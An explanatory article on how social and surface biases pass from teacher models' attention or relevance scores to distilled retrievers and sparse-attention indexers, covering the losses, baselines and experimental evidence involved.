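# Bias amplification when retrievers and language models are distilled from biased attention or relevance scores

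## What are distilled attention and retrieval scores, and when is a bias amplified?

Many search systems use small models trained to rank documents by copying a larger model's scores, a method called knowledge distillation. If those scores favour one group of people or one style of text, the small model can learn the same preference. Sometimes its preference ends up stronger than the larger model's, or stronger than the skew in the data, which researchers call bias amplification.

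Suppose someone searches an online encyclopedia for "Who is a famous scientist?" and 60% of the matching passages are about men. A small search model, trained to reproduce a large model's scores, ranks the passages, and 70% of its top results are about men. Much of that majority comes from the encyclopedia. The other ten percentage points could come from the large model's scores, the small model's limited capacity, or the copying process, and we can't tell which from the results alone.

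### How a search model scores a passage

A retriever is a model that selects documents for a query from a large collection. Most current retrievers turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. *MultiContrievers* (2024) defines a document's relevance as the dot product of its embedding with the query's, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. With lists of only two numbers, a query (1, 2) and a passage (2, 3) give 2 + 6 = 8, while the same query and a passage (3, 0) give 3, so the (2, 3) passage ranks higher. Topic, gender, length and tone can all affect the numbers in an embedding, and the dot product combines their effects into a single score.

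A retriever of this kind is a bi-encoder, which encodes the query and the document separately. The operator can therefore compute the embeddings of millions of passages in advance and, when a query arrives, only has to find the largest dot products. However, the model never compares the wording of the question with the wording of the passage. A cross-encoder does, because it reads the two together and produces one score for the pair, but it has to run once for every pair, which is far too slow for a whole collection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which a bi-encoder fetches perhaps 50 documents and a cross-encoder reorders them and keeps the best three to five.

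Scores can also come from a reader, the language model that answers a question from the retrieved documents in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). At each step, the reader's attention gives every piece of its input a positive weight. The weights sum to one, so more attention to one passage means less for the others. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, trained a retriever to match how a reader's attention is distributed across the passages, assuming that passages that receive more attention are more useful.

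### What it means to copy a score

In distillation, a student model learns to copy the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher here may be a reader, a cross-encoder or a large embedding model. The main reason to distill is speed. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) describes distilling a large embedding model's scores as established practice, and its two students encode queries 3.3 and 9.2 times faster than the teacher.

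The teacher and the student score the same small set of documents for each training query, the candidate set. Their raw scores may lie on different scales, so a common recipe first applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights come from the same function. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) applies it to relevance scores and trains a retriever to match the shares that a cross-encoder gives. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the teacher's share for document i and qᵢ is the student's. It is zero when the shares match for every document and positive otherwise.

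An example with three passages shows how this affects a bias. Passages A and B answer the question about a famous scientist equally well, but A answers with a man and B with a woman. Passage C is off topic.

| | A (man) | B (woman) | C (off topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's shares | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Student's scores before training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student's shares before training | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
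| Contribution to the KL divergence | 0.30 | −0.13 | −0.05 |

The divergence is 0.12. Training reduces it by moving each of the student's scores in proportion to the difference between the two shares, here up for A, down for B and slightly down for C. The divergence reaches zero only when the student also scores A a full point above B. The student initially scored these two equally good passages the same, and the loss penalized it for doing so because the formula doesn't separate the part of the teacher's score that reflects relevance from the part that reflects gender.

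Developers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 flattens the teacher's shares to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) explains that developers raise the temperature because, at a temperature of 1, a confident teacher gives almost no share to the options it ranks low, so the student learns little about how the teacher compares them.

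### Two kinds of bias

A social bias is a systematic skew towards or against a group of people or a viewpoint. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Who is a famous singer?" A retriever that leans towards men may return a document about Michael Jackson, while a document collection that leans towards women makes one about Whitney Houston more likely. Both answers are correct, so a user is unlikely to notice the skew, which only shows up over many queries. Skewed rankings can also change people's opinions. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Epstein and Robertson in which manipulated search results shifted people's voting preferences by 20% or more.

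A surface preference is a preference for a feature unrelated to relevance, such as a document's length, its style or the position of the answer in it. This harms the user more directly, because the user gets a worse document. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in one such feature. For a query about when "Seyhun" was born, retrievers gave a higher score to a biography that used this spelling than to the same biography with "Houshang Seyhoun", although both contained the date. When several of these preferences together favored a decoy without the answer, retrievers scored the right document above the decoy in less than 10% of cases.

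The two kinds of bias may not be separate in practice. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) found in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that retrievers favour comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics over niche or fragmentary texts. If biographies of some group tend to be short and scattered, this preference would lower their ranking even if the retriever had no bias about the group itself. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to consider evidence about surface preferences when studying social bias.

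### Inherited and amplified

A bias is inherited when the student shows it to about the same degree as its teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) gives a clear example from image recognition. A student trained without a teacher classified gender from faces about equally well for all races. After it learned to copy a teacher that was more accurate on average but weak on one race, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on that race and was no longer fair.

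Amplified bias is harder to define because it depends on the baseline used for comparison. The term comes from computer vision, where, according to *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), it means bias beyond what the training data contains. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, likewise compare a model's predictions with training-data statistics, whereas Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, compare them with the underlying ground truth. Under all these definitions, a model that exactly reproduces an imbalance in its baseline does not amplify bias, but it may still be unfair.

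Studies of search can use yet another baseline without making the change obvious. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) found that neural ranking models intensify gender bias relative to BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. They point out that their measure ignores how unevenly the collection itself represents men and women. This does not undermine comparisons between models on the same collection, but their result cannot show whether a model exaggerates the collection's own skew.

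### Four baselines

For a distilled retriever, four baselines matter.

The most obvious baseline is the collection. Kulshrestha and colleagues used it in a study of 25 political queries on Twitter. They averaged the political leaning of all the tweets that matched a query and called this the input bias. It is the leaning a user would see if the site showed matching tweets at random. The output bias is the leaning of the ranked list, with more weight on the top ranks, and the ranking bias is the difference between the output bias and the input bias. The right items to count are the matching ones, because a collection may be balanced as a whole and still have mostly male passages on physics.

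Human relevance labels, which record the documents people judged relevant to each query, are a second possible yardstick, though an imperfect one. *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the passages labelled relevant to 1,405 queries about women with those labelled relevant to as many queries about men. The queries and passages came from MS MARCO, a large set of search-engine questions and web passages. The passages for queries about women expressed more anxiety and sadness, while those for queries about men expressed more anger, achievement and power. The study did not compare labelled passages with unlabelled ones, so these differences may come from the collection as much as from the people who labelled it.

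There is less evidence that a document's gender sways the labellers themselves. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, had 50 people rate male and female versions of the same documents for six queries, such as "how to become ceo". The stereotypical version scored slightly higher for five of the six relevant documents, but none of these differences was statistically significant. One difference among the non-relevant documents was significant, and it ran against the stereotype, but one such result in twelve tests is close to what chance would produce. With six queries, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

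When people say that a student "amplified" a bias, they are usually comparing it with its teacher. The last baseline is an undistilled student, a model of the same size and design trained on the same data without the teacher's scores.

Whether a bias counts as amplified depends on which of these is chosen. The following figures, invented for the encyclopedia search, each give the share of passages about men.

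| Baseline | Share about men | Distilled student (70%) compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching passages in the collection | 60% | 10 points higher |
| Passages that people labelled relevant | 70% | no difference |
| Teacher's top results | 66% | 4 points higher |
| Undistilled student's top results | 67% | 3 points higher |

The distilled student shows a large amplification when compared with the collection, none when compared with the labels, and four points when compared with the teacher. Those four points are not entirely due to distillation, because the student also differs from the teacher in size and often in design, and the undistilled student already leans one point further than the teacher. Only the comparison between the two students holds everything but distillation fixed, and it gives an effect of three points.

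The last two comparisons can give opposite results. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained a small language model to recognise toxic posts, once by itself and once by copying a larger one. They measured how far error rates differed between posts about different genders, taking the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The gap was 1.63 percentage points for the teacher, 4.79 for the undistilled student and, at a temperature of 1, 4.35 for the distilled student. The distilled student was therefore much less fair than the teacher but slightly fairer than the undistilled student. Comparing it only with the teacher would wrongly suggest that distillation had caused the unfairness, when the small model was even less fair without it.

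*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) compares students both with their teachers and with models trained without distillation. It examines how much models rely on misleading cues in the data, which is not a social bias, but a study of social bias in retrievers could use the same design.

Even an undistilled student can learn from the teacher without seeing its scores, because developers often let the teacher choose which wrong documents the student trains against. Dubovikov and colleagues found that, on documents chosen this way, simple relevance labels taught the student about as well as the teacher's scores did, and they concluded that the teacher's value lay in the choice. Comparing such a student with a distilled one can show what the scores add, but a bias that enters through the choice of documents would affect both students and so would not show up in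 the comparison. Chance can also affect the result. *MultiContrievers*, which comes with a suite of 25 retrievers, studies how social bias varies with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. A three-point gap between two single models could come from the seed alone.

### Which links have evidence

A bias that reaches a user through a distilled retriever passes from the data to the teacher, then to the student, and then through the student's results to the answer. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly in separate experiments.

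There is good experimental evidence that retrievers learn surface preferences from their training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on sets in which the answer was always at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the document. Each model came to favour the answer position in its training set. Valentini and colleagues put a meaningless tag in 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on this data had more trouble finding relevant documents without the tag. Neither experiment used a teacher's scores.

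Evidence for the link from teacher to student comes from language models and image classifiers that sort inputs into classes, as in the toxic-post experiment. Those models do not rank documents. For the link from retriever to answer, Kim and colleagues connected retrievers with varying gender and political bias to six language models. They found that the bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the retriever, more steeply for gender than for politics.

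Researchers have hardly tested how a teacher's attention or relevance scores affect a retriever's social bias, and no published study appears to measure such bias in a retriever with and without distillation. Dubovikov and colleagues warn that students can inherit a teacher's ranking biases, but their experiments measure only retrieval quality. A student does not necessarily mirror its teacher. *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) reports the results of distilling each of four large embedding models into the same small one. The teacher with the highest retrieval score (72.9) produced the worst student (61.6), and the teacher with the lowest score (69.5) produced the best (64.5). A teacher's gender skew may transfer just as unevenly, so it would have to be measured in the student directly.

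## How does a retriever learn from a reader's attention?

A retriever normally learns from pairs of questions and passages that people have marked as relevant, but for many tasks nobody has collected such pairs. Developers sometimes treat every passage that contains the answer as relevant instead. Izacard and Grave show how this can go wrong with the question "where was Ada Lovelace born?" The sentence "Ada Lovelace died in 1852 ..." contains the answer, London, but is about her death.

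Their method, attention distillation, needs only questions and answers, because the reader's attention takes the place of the labels.

### From attention to one score per passage

The reader in their experiments was Fusion-in-Decoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder pairs the question with each passage separately and turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The decoder then uses the lists from all the passages at once to write the answer, one token at a time.

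The decoder draws on the passages through attention. It computes a query vector Q from the answer so far, and a key vector Kⱼ and a value vector Vⱼ for each passage token j. The token's raw attention score is the dot product of the query and the key:

αⱼ = Q · Kⱼ

The softmax function turns the raw scores into weights, and the decoder adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights. A token's key therefore determines how much attention it gets, and its value determines what it adds to the sum. In each of the decoder's 12 layers, 12 attention heads do this in parallel with different learned parameters, so a passage of 100 tokens has 14,400 raw scores for each token of the answer.

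Izacard and Grave reduced these to one score per passage by taking the raw scores for the first token of the answer and averaging them:

G(q, p) = average of αⱼ over all tokens j in passage p, all layers and all heads

Here q is the question. They also tried other ways of combining the scores and compared the resulting retrievers by top-20 recall, the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer. Averaging over each passage's tokens, the layers and the heads gave 76.4%. Taking the maximum over tokens instead gave 72.5%, while taking it over layers or heads made little difference (75.5% and 76.1%).

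A passage's score also depends on which other passages are present. The encoder processes each passage separately, so a passage's keys stay the same, but after the first layer the decoder's query vector contains information from all the passages. A passage about Marie Curie could score differently among passages about other physicists than among passages about Paris. Measuring a reader's gender bias would therefore require candidate sets like the ones in training.

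Izacard and Grave tested whether the attention scores identify useful passages. They retrieved 100 passages per question with DPR, a retriever trained on labelled pairs. When the reader used all 100, its answer exactly matched the reference answer for 48.2% of questions. This fell to 42.9% when it used only DPR's ten highest-ranked passages, but only to 46.8% when it used the ten that had received the most attention.

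This is good evidence that attention identifies passages that help this reader. It's weaker evidence about relevance in general, because the same model produced both the attention and the answers. If a reader made better use of passages about men, a selection skewed towards men could also do well on this test.

### Three ways to copy the scores

The student is a bi-encoder whose score S(q, p) is the usual dot product divided by a constant. Training turns the teacher's and student's scores into shares and minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, as in the earlier example with three passages.

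Izacard and Grave compared this with two other losses. The mean squared error compares the raw scores directly:

L_MSE = Σₚ (S(q, p) − G(q, p))²

The max-margin loss looks only at the order of each pair of passages:

L_rank = Σ max(0, γ − sign(G(q, p₁) − G(q, p₂)) × (S(q, p₁) − S(q, p₂)))

If the teacher scores p₁ above p₂, this loss is positive until the student scores p₁ above p₂ by at least the margin γ. The size of the teacher's gap does not affect the loss.

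The following results come from one round of training on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The max-margin row uses γ = 0.2, which gave the best answers of the three margins tested.

| Loss | Top-5 recall | Top-20 recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 46.5% | 61.2% | 40.6% |
| Max-margin | 60.3% | 73.5% | 45.8% |
| KL divergence | 64.7% | 76.4% | 46.8% |

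Mean squared error probably did worst because it also makes the student reproduce the overall level of the teacher's scores, which has no effect on the ranking.

The losses would also affect a bias differently, although the experiment didn't test this. In the example with three passages, the KL divergence pushed the student to copy the teacher's one-point preference for the passage about a man, and the squared error would do the same. The max-margin loss with γ = 0.2 falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2, so the student's preference could end up much smaller than the teacher's. But if the teacher's gap were only 0.01, the max-margin loss would still push the student toward a gap of 0.2, twenty times as large.

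At about the same time, Yang and Seo (2020), in *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?*, distilled a reader by training the retriever to match the reader's explicit ranking score for each passage instead of its attention. Training a reader to produce this score requires information about which passages contain the answer. Attention is available from any reader that can answer the questions, but it isn't trained to rank passages.

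### The training loop

The first set of passages may be poor, so Izacard and Grave repeat the procedure with better ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the reader to answer the questions from the current passages.
2. Compute the reader's attention score for every passage.
3. Train the retriever to match these scores.
4. Fetch new passages for each question with the new retriever.

In each round, the reader usually restarts from its original weights, while the retriever continues training from its weights in the previous round. The retriever also selects the passages used to train the next reader, so a bias could compound from round to round.

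They ran the loop from three sets of starting passages. DPR's passages gave the best results, with a top-20 recall of 82.4% on NaturalQuestions after two rounds, but DPR had already learned from labelled pairs. The other two sets came from BM25, a keyword search method, and BERT, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained for retrieval and found very few relevant passages. The table shows top-20 recall for these two sets on NaturalQuestions and on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

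| Round | NaturalQuestions, BERT start | NaturalQuestions, keyword start | TriviaQA, BERT start | TriviaQA, keyword start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.8% | 59.3% | 4.6% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 32.2% | 76.4% | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 80.4% | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| 4 | – | – | 76.4% | – |

The loop made up for most of a very bad start, but after three rounds on NaturalQuestions the two retrievers were still 12 points apart. The gap might have closed with more rounds, because the BERT version was still improving quickly and the keyword version had stopped. Even so, the starting passages affected the result for a long time. The reader can't score a passage that the retriever never fetched, so a social skew in the starting passages might last as long.

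These recall figures have the same weakness as the Lovelace example, because a passage counts as a success whenever it contains the answer. Izacard and Grave acknowledge this and treat the final answers as the measure that matters.

### Atlas and the size of the value vectors

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) changed how the teacher's score is computed in *Atlas*, a language model that retrieves documents while it learns. The decoder's attention output is the sum of αₙvₙ over all tokens n, where αₙ is the attention weight and vₙ the value vector. A token with a large weight adds almost nothing to this sum if its value vector is very short. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector, αₙ‖vₙ‖, before averaging. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1 then scores 0.5, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 scores 0.8.

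The new score worked slightly better than the original. It is closer to what a token contributes to the reader's calculation, but that contribution may include more than relevance. If a passage affects the answer partly because it is about a man, the score reflects that too.

Izacard and colleagues compared attention distillation with three other losses, including perplexity distillation. In perplexity distillation, the reader receives one document at a time, and the document's score depends on how likely the reader is to produce the correct answer from it. The results below are averages over three tasks, after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples.

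| Retriever during pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| Perplexity distillation | 45.7 | 51.0 |

"Atlas: Few-shot Learning with Retrieval Augmented Language Models" found no systematic difference between the losses it compared for training the retriever, and used perplexity distillation for the final model because it tended to be more stable. A document's perplexity score doesn't depend on the other candidates, so it would be easier to check for bias one document at a time. The score can still be biased, for instance if the reader model assigns higher probability to men's names.

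### When the reader is a poor teacher

In the original loop, the reader always learned to answer the questions before its attention was used as a training target for the retriever. In *Unveiling the Magic*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024) tested what happens without that step. Their reader was Falcon-1b, a small decoder-only language model, which takes the question and all the documents as a single text. Their retriever, Contriever, returned five documents per question. They measured the top-5 hit rate, which is the share of questions for which at least one of those five documents contains the answer.

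| Training | Hit rate, NaturalQuestions | Hit rate, TriviaQA | Exact match, NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader tuned, retriever unchanged | 0.391 | 0.516 | 31.8% |
| Retriever distilled from the untuned reader | 0.030 | 0.022 | 27.2% |
| Retriever distilled from the tuned reader | 0.645 | 0.643 | 35.2% |

Distillation from the untuned reader made the retriever almost useless, while the same method with the tuned reader raised its hit rate on NaturalQuestions by well over half. The retriever copies whatever the attention scores contain, whether or not it is useful.

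The last column shows that a developer could easily miss the damage. With the ruined retriever, only about 3% of questions came with a document containing the answer, yet the system still answered 27.2% correctly. The reader must have answered most of those from what it learned in its own training. If a retrieval failure this severe lowers accuracy by less than five points, a moderate skew towards one gender might not noticeably affect accuracy.

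Li and colleagues looked at which tokens received attention in 1,000 examples from each setting. The good readers attended mainly to tokens similar to the answer and to the nouns in the question. On NaturalQuestions, the 5% of tokens most similar to the answer had an average attention score of 0.039 in the original reader, 0.017 after the failed training, 0.052 in the tuned reader, and 0.066 after successful distillation.

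They turned these patterns into two indicators of a good teacher. The first is high attention to answer-like tokens and a high correlation between a token's attention and its similarity to the answer. The second is high attention to tokens similar to the nouns in the question and a correlation above 0.3 between a token's attention and its similarity to those nouns. Both indicators come from models with about a billion parameters. Only part of the first held for a version of Atlas, and neither held for perplexity distillation.

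Neither indicator tests for bias, because neither compares passages about different groups. A biased reader could even score well on the first. Suppose the recorded answer to "Who is a famous scientist?" is Albert Einstein. A reader that gives nearly all its attention to the passage about Einstein, and almost none to an equally good one about Marie Curie, scores very well. If most recorded answers to such questions are men, a reader that has learned this pattern looks like an excellent teacher on this indicator.

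### Does attention measure relevance?

Researchers already disagreed about what attention weights mean when these experiments began. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of how much each part of the input affected the output, and that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. The alternative patterns did badly on a further diagnostic test, which suggests that the learned attention contained useful information.

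Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older kind of model, and the dispute remains open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) studies models closer to Fusion-in-Decoder, because they also have a decoder that attends to an encoder's output. It found that attention captured 52–75% of the relevance that a separate method assigned to that output.

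Attention distillation only needs attention to rank passages reasonably well on average, not to explain the answer. The kind of errors attention makes matters much more for bias. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of training questions, but the retriever can learn systematic errors along with relevance. Researchers have found several systematic errors in attention.

A document's position can affect how much attention it receives. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave a decoder-only model a question and up to 20 documents in one long prompt. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. The researchers then put the document with the answer in the middle, the hardest place, and checked whether it was among the three that received the most attention.

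| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Picking three at random | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raw attention | 0.364 | 0.205 |
| Attention corrected for position | 0.743 | 0.683 |

Raw attention was only slightly better than chance. Hsieh and colleagues corrected it by measuring how much attention a dummy document receives at each position and subtracting that amount. The large improvement shows that attention contained information about relevance that the position effect had hidden.

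The same problem need not arise in Fusion-in-Decoder, whose encoder processes passages separately, but it could affect a decoder-only reader like Falcon-1b. The retriever isn't given a passage's position in the reader's prompt, so it can learn this error only if position correlates with some feature of the passage. This can easily happen when the prompt lists passages in the order the retriever ranked them. The passages it ranks first then get extra attention because of their position, and training reinforces the ranking. Shuffling the passages during training should turn most of this effect into random noise.

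A document's wording can also skew its attention score. *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that rank documents directly by a language model's attention. It found that the model attends too much to words that also appear in the query, so irrelevant documents containing those words score highly. It also cites earlier evidence that longer documents and meaningless tokens such as punctuation receive too much attention. Li and colleagues had treated attention to the question's nouns as a sign of a good teacher, but that attention may partly reflect the same error.

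Tian and colleagues reduced the weight of query words that occur in many candidate documents, and lowered the scores of documents whose attention fell on only a few tokens. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average ranking quality across 11 datasets from 48.5 to 49.3 on a 100-point scale. The gain is small, so either these errors do limited harm to ranking or the correction removes only part of them.

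Averaging over all attention heads can also make the ranking worse. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, looked for heads that give more attention to a relevant document than to similar but irrelevant ones. They selected eight heads, fewer than 1% of the total. In each of the four language models they tested, these eight ranked documents better than all heads together, on average across 15 datasets. With a Mistral model, the eight heads scored 50.9 and all heads together scored 47.9, below the 49.1 of the retriever that had supplied the documents.

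Izacard and Grave averaged the reader's attention over all heads and got good results, perhaps because they had first tuned the reader on the task. But the average still includes heads that help little in judging relevance, and any that respond to gender.

Many of these ranking systems already correct for attention that doesn't depend on the query. They run the model a second time with an empty query such as "N/A" and subtract the attention each token receives in that run. If a model gave more attention to men's names whatever the query, this would remove much of the excess. It would not remove a preference that appears only when the query mentions a scientist or a chief executive, as stereotypes often do, because that preference is absent when the query is "N/A".

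### Where developers use attention distillation now

The original method now seems uncommon for training text retrievers. *ImpRAG* (2025), which trains a retriever and a language model together, uses perplexity distillation, as Atlas did. Other systems don't train a student model. *AttentionRetriever* (2026), for example, scores the sentences of a long document using the attention in selected layers of a language model, so any bias in that attention directly affects the ranking.

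Attention distillation is still used to train retrievers that search images of document pages. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval*, divided each page into small patches and recorded how a large vision-language model spread its attention over them for a given question. The retriever then learned to match the question to the same patches. On a difficult benchmark, this raised the quality score of its first result from 0.548 to 0.618 out of 1.

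Cui and colleagues used attention only on pages already labelled relevant, because they considered it meaningless on the others. The retriever therefore learns which pages to prefer from the labels, and which part of a page to match from the attention. This gives the teacher less opportunity to pass on a preference for pages about one group, though it could still pass on a preference for certain content within a page. In one version they also divided the attention for the question by the attention for a request to describe the image in general. Like the "N/A" correction, this can't remove a preference that only appears with certain questions.

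The largest current use is inside language models. In ordinary attention, a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small "lightning indexer" that uses little computation to score the earlier tokens. For each token, the main model attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. The indexer works like a retriever, except that it selects tokens from the model's input instead of documents from a collection.

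DeepSeek trained the indexer by attention distillation in two stages. In the first, which took 1,000 steps, the main model stayed fixed and used full attention. The indexer learned to match the main model's attention, summed over all heads and normalised to sum to one, by minimising the KL divergence from it. In the second stage, which took 15,000 steps, the main model learned to work with only the selected tokens, and the indexer continued to match the main model's attention, but only on those tokens.

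*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the same two stages. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method used in MiniMax-M3, a publicly released model, whose indexer selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens.

The second stage has a weakness that also affects retrievers. As *HyScale* (2026) explains, the loss changes the indexer only through the scores of entries the indexer has already selected. Suppose four passages would receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the main model's full attention, and the indexer leaves out the second. The other three then get 57%, 29% and 14% of the remaining attention. If the indexer matches these shares exactly, the loss is zero, even though the indexer has dropped a passage that would have received 30% of the full attention. That passage's score can rise again only as a side effect of training on other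 text.

If the indexer tended to drop passages about women, this loss would not correct that. The first stage offers some protection because the indexer learns from the whole input during it. Lai and colleagues use such a stage to avoid random selections early in training, and they always include the block that contains the current token. They also report that nearly every token can end up selecting the same early block. This probably reflects position more than content, like the extra attention that Hsieh and colleagues found at the start of a prompt.

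DeepSeek compared the new model with its predecessor on standard benchmarks, user ratings and long-input tests, and found no substantial loss. But these averages could stay the same even if the indexer favoured one group's passages. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) tests the indexer more directly. It takes the tokens that receive the most weight under full attention and measures what share of them the indexer also selects. Computing this share separately for passages about women and about men would show whether the indexer misses more of these tokens in one group than in the other.

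## What does a retriever take from another model's relevance scores?

Developers train cross-encoders specifically to score relevance, whereas attention is a by-product of answering questions. Score distillation trains a retriever to match those scores, or the scores of a large embedding model. *Beyond Hard Negatives* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from a cross-encoder as a standard way to train retrievers.

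Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation*, timed a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder on 1,000 passages for one query. The cross-encoder took 950 milliseconds and the bi-encoder, using stored embeddings, took 23, but the bi-encoder's rankings were 13% worse. They hoped to narrow this gap in ranking quality by distillation.

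### Matching the gap between two passages

One obstacle was that the two kinds of model score on different scales. The cross-encoder gave relevant passages positive scores and other passages negative ones on average, while the bi-encoder's dot products were high for both. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore trained the student to match only the margin, the difference between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage. They called the loss MarginMSE:

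L = average of [(S(q, p⁺) − S(q, p⁻)) − (T(q, p⁺) − T(q, p⁻))]²

S is the student's score, T is the teacher's, p⁺ is a passage labelled relevant to the query q, and p⁻ is another passage. If the teacher scores the two passages 5 and −3, a student that scores them 108 and 100 has a loss of zero, because both margins are 8.

Developers train the cross-encoder on human labels, compute its scores for all the training pairs once, and then train the student on the stored scores. Hofstätter and colleagues published their stored scores for others to use, so any bias in them could spread to many student models.

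nDCG@10 measures how well a model orders its first ten results, with 1 being perfect. On MS MARCO, the bi-encoder scored 0.373 without a teacher, 0.387 when trained to match the teacher's raw scores, and 0.388 with MarginMSE, so nearly all of the gain came from having a teacher rather than from using MarginMSE.

MarginMSE uses the human labels only to decide which passage is p⁺. If the teacher scores p⁻ higher, the margin is negative and the student learns to rank p⁻ above p⁺, contrary to the label. The teachers agreed with the labels on over 98% of pairs. The researchers checked a few dozen of the reversals and near-ties and found that the teachers were mostly right.

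That agreement supports the teacher's relevance judgments but doesn't rule out bias, since the labels don't specify how large a margin should be. In the earlier example, the teacher gave a score of 2 to passage A, about a man, 1 to the equally good passage B, about a woman, and 0 to the off-topic passage C. Its margins of 2 for A over C and 1 for B over C both agree with the labels. But a student that matches these margins scores A one point above B, even if training never compares A with B.

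Averaging the scores of three cross-encoders produced better students in most cases. Averaging should also cancel biases that differ between the teachers, but not a bias that all three learned from the MS MARCO labels.

### How TAS-B learned from two teachers

MarginMSE became better known through TAS-B, a small retriever trained in under 48 hours on a single consumer graphics card (Hofstätter, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling*). Other researchers later measured a preference for machine-written text in TAS-B.

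They sorted 400,000 MS MARCO queries into 2,000 clusters by topic. Each training step used 32 queries from one cluster, each with a relevant and a non-relevant passage. The student also learned from pairing every query with the other queries' passages. These extra pairs were informative because the queries shared a topic. For example, one cluster contained "where is the lungs located" and "where is the thorax in humans", and a passage about the thorax is a plausible wrong answer to the question about lungs. With randomly chosen queries, most of the extra passages would have been obviously irrelevant.

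The "B" in the name stands for "balanced". Most non-relevant passages are easy to reject, so random sampling yields many pairs that have a large margin and offer little to learn from. Hofstätter and colleagues divided each query's pairs into ten ranges by the size of the teacher's margin, picked a range at random, and then picked a pair from it.

The three cross-encoders' stored scores were the teacher for each query's own pair. Running cross-encoders on all the extra pairs would have taken too much compute, so a second teacher, ColBERT, scored those. ColBERT encodes the query and the passage separately but keeps a list of numbers for each word, so it is more precise than a bi-encoder and needs much less compute than a cross-encoder. The student minimised MarginMSE for both teachers, with a weight of 0.75 on the ColBERT term.

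On 43 test queries with detailed human labels, TAS-B reached an nDCG@10 of 0.712. The same model without teachers or topic clusters reached 0.602, and BM25 reached 0.501. Using KL divergence instead of MarginMSE for the extra pairs gave 0.681.

ColBERT, one of TAS-B's two teachers, had learned from the cross-encoders' scores, so a preference in the cross-encoders could have reached TAS-B both directly and through ColBERT. Nobody appears to have tested whether TAS-B's preference for machine-written text came from its teachers.

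### Matching a whole list, and choosing what goes in it

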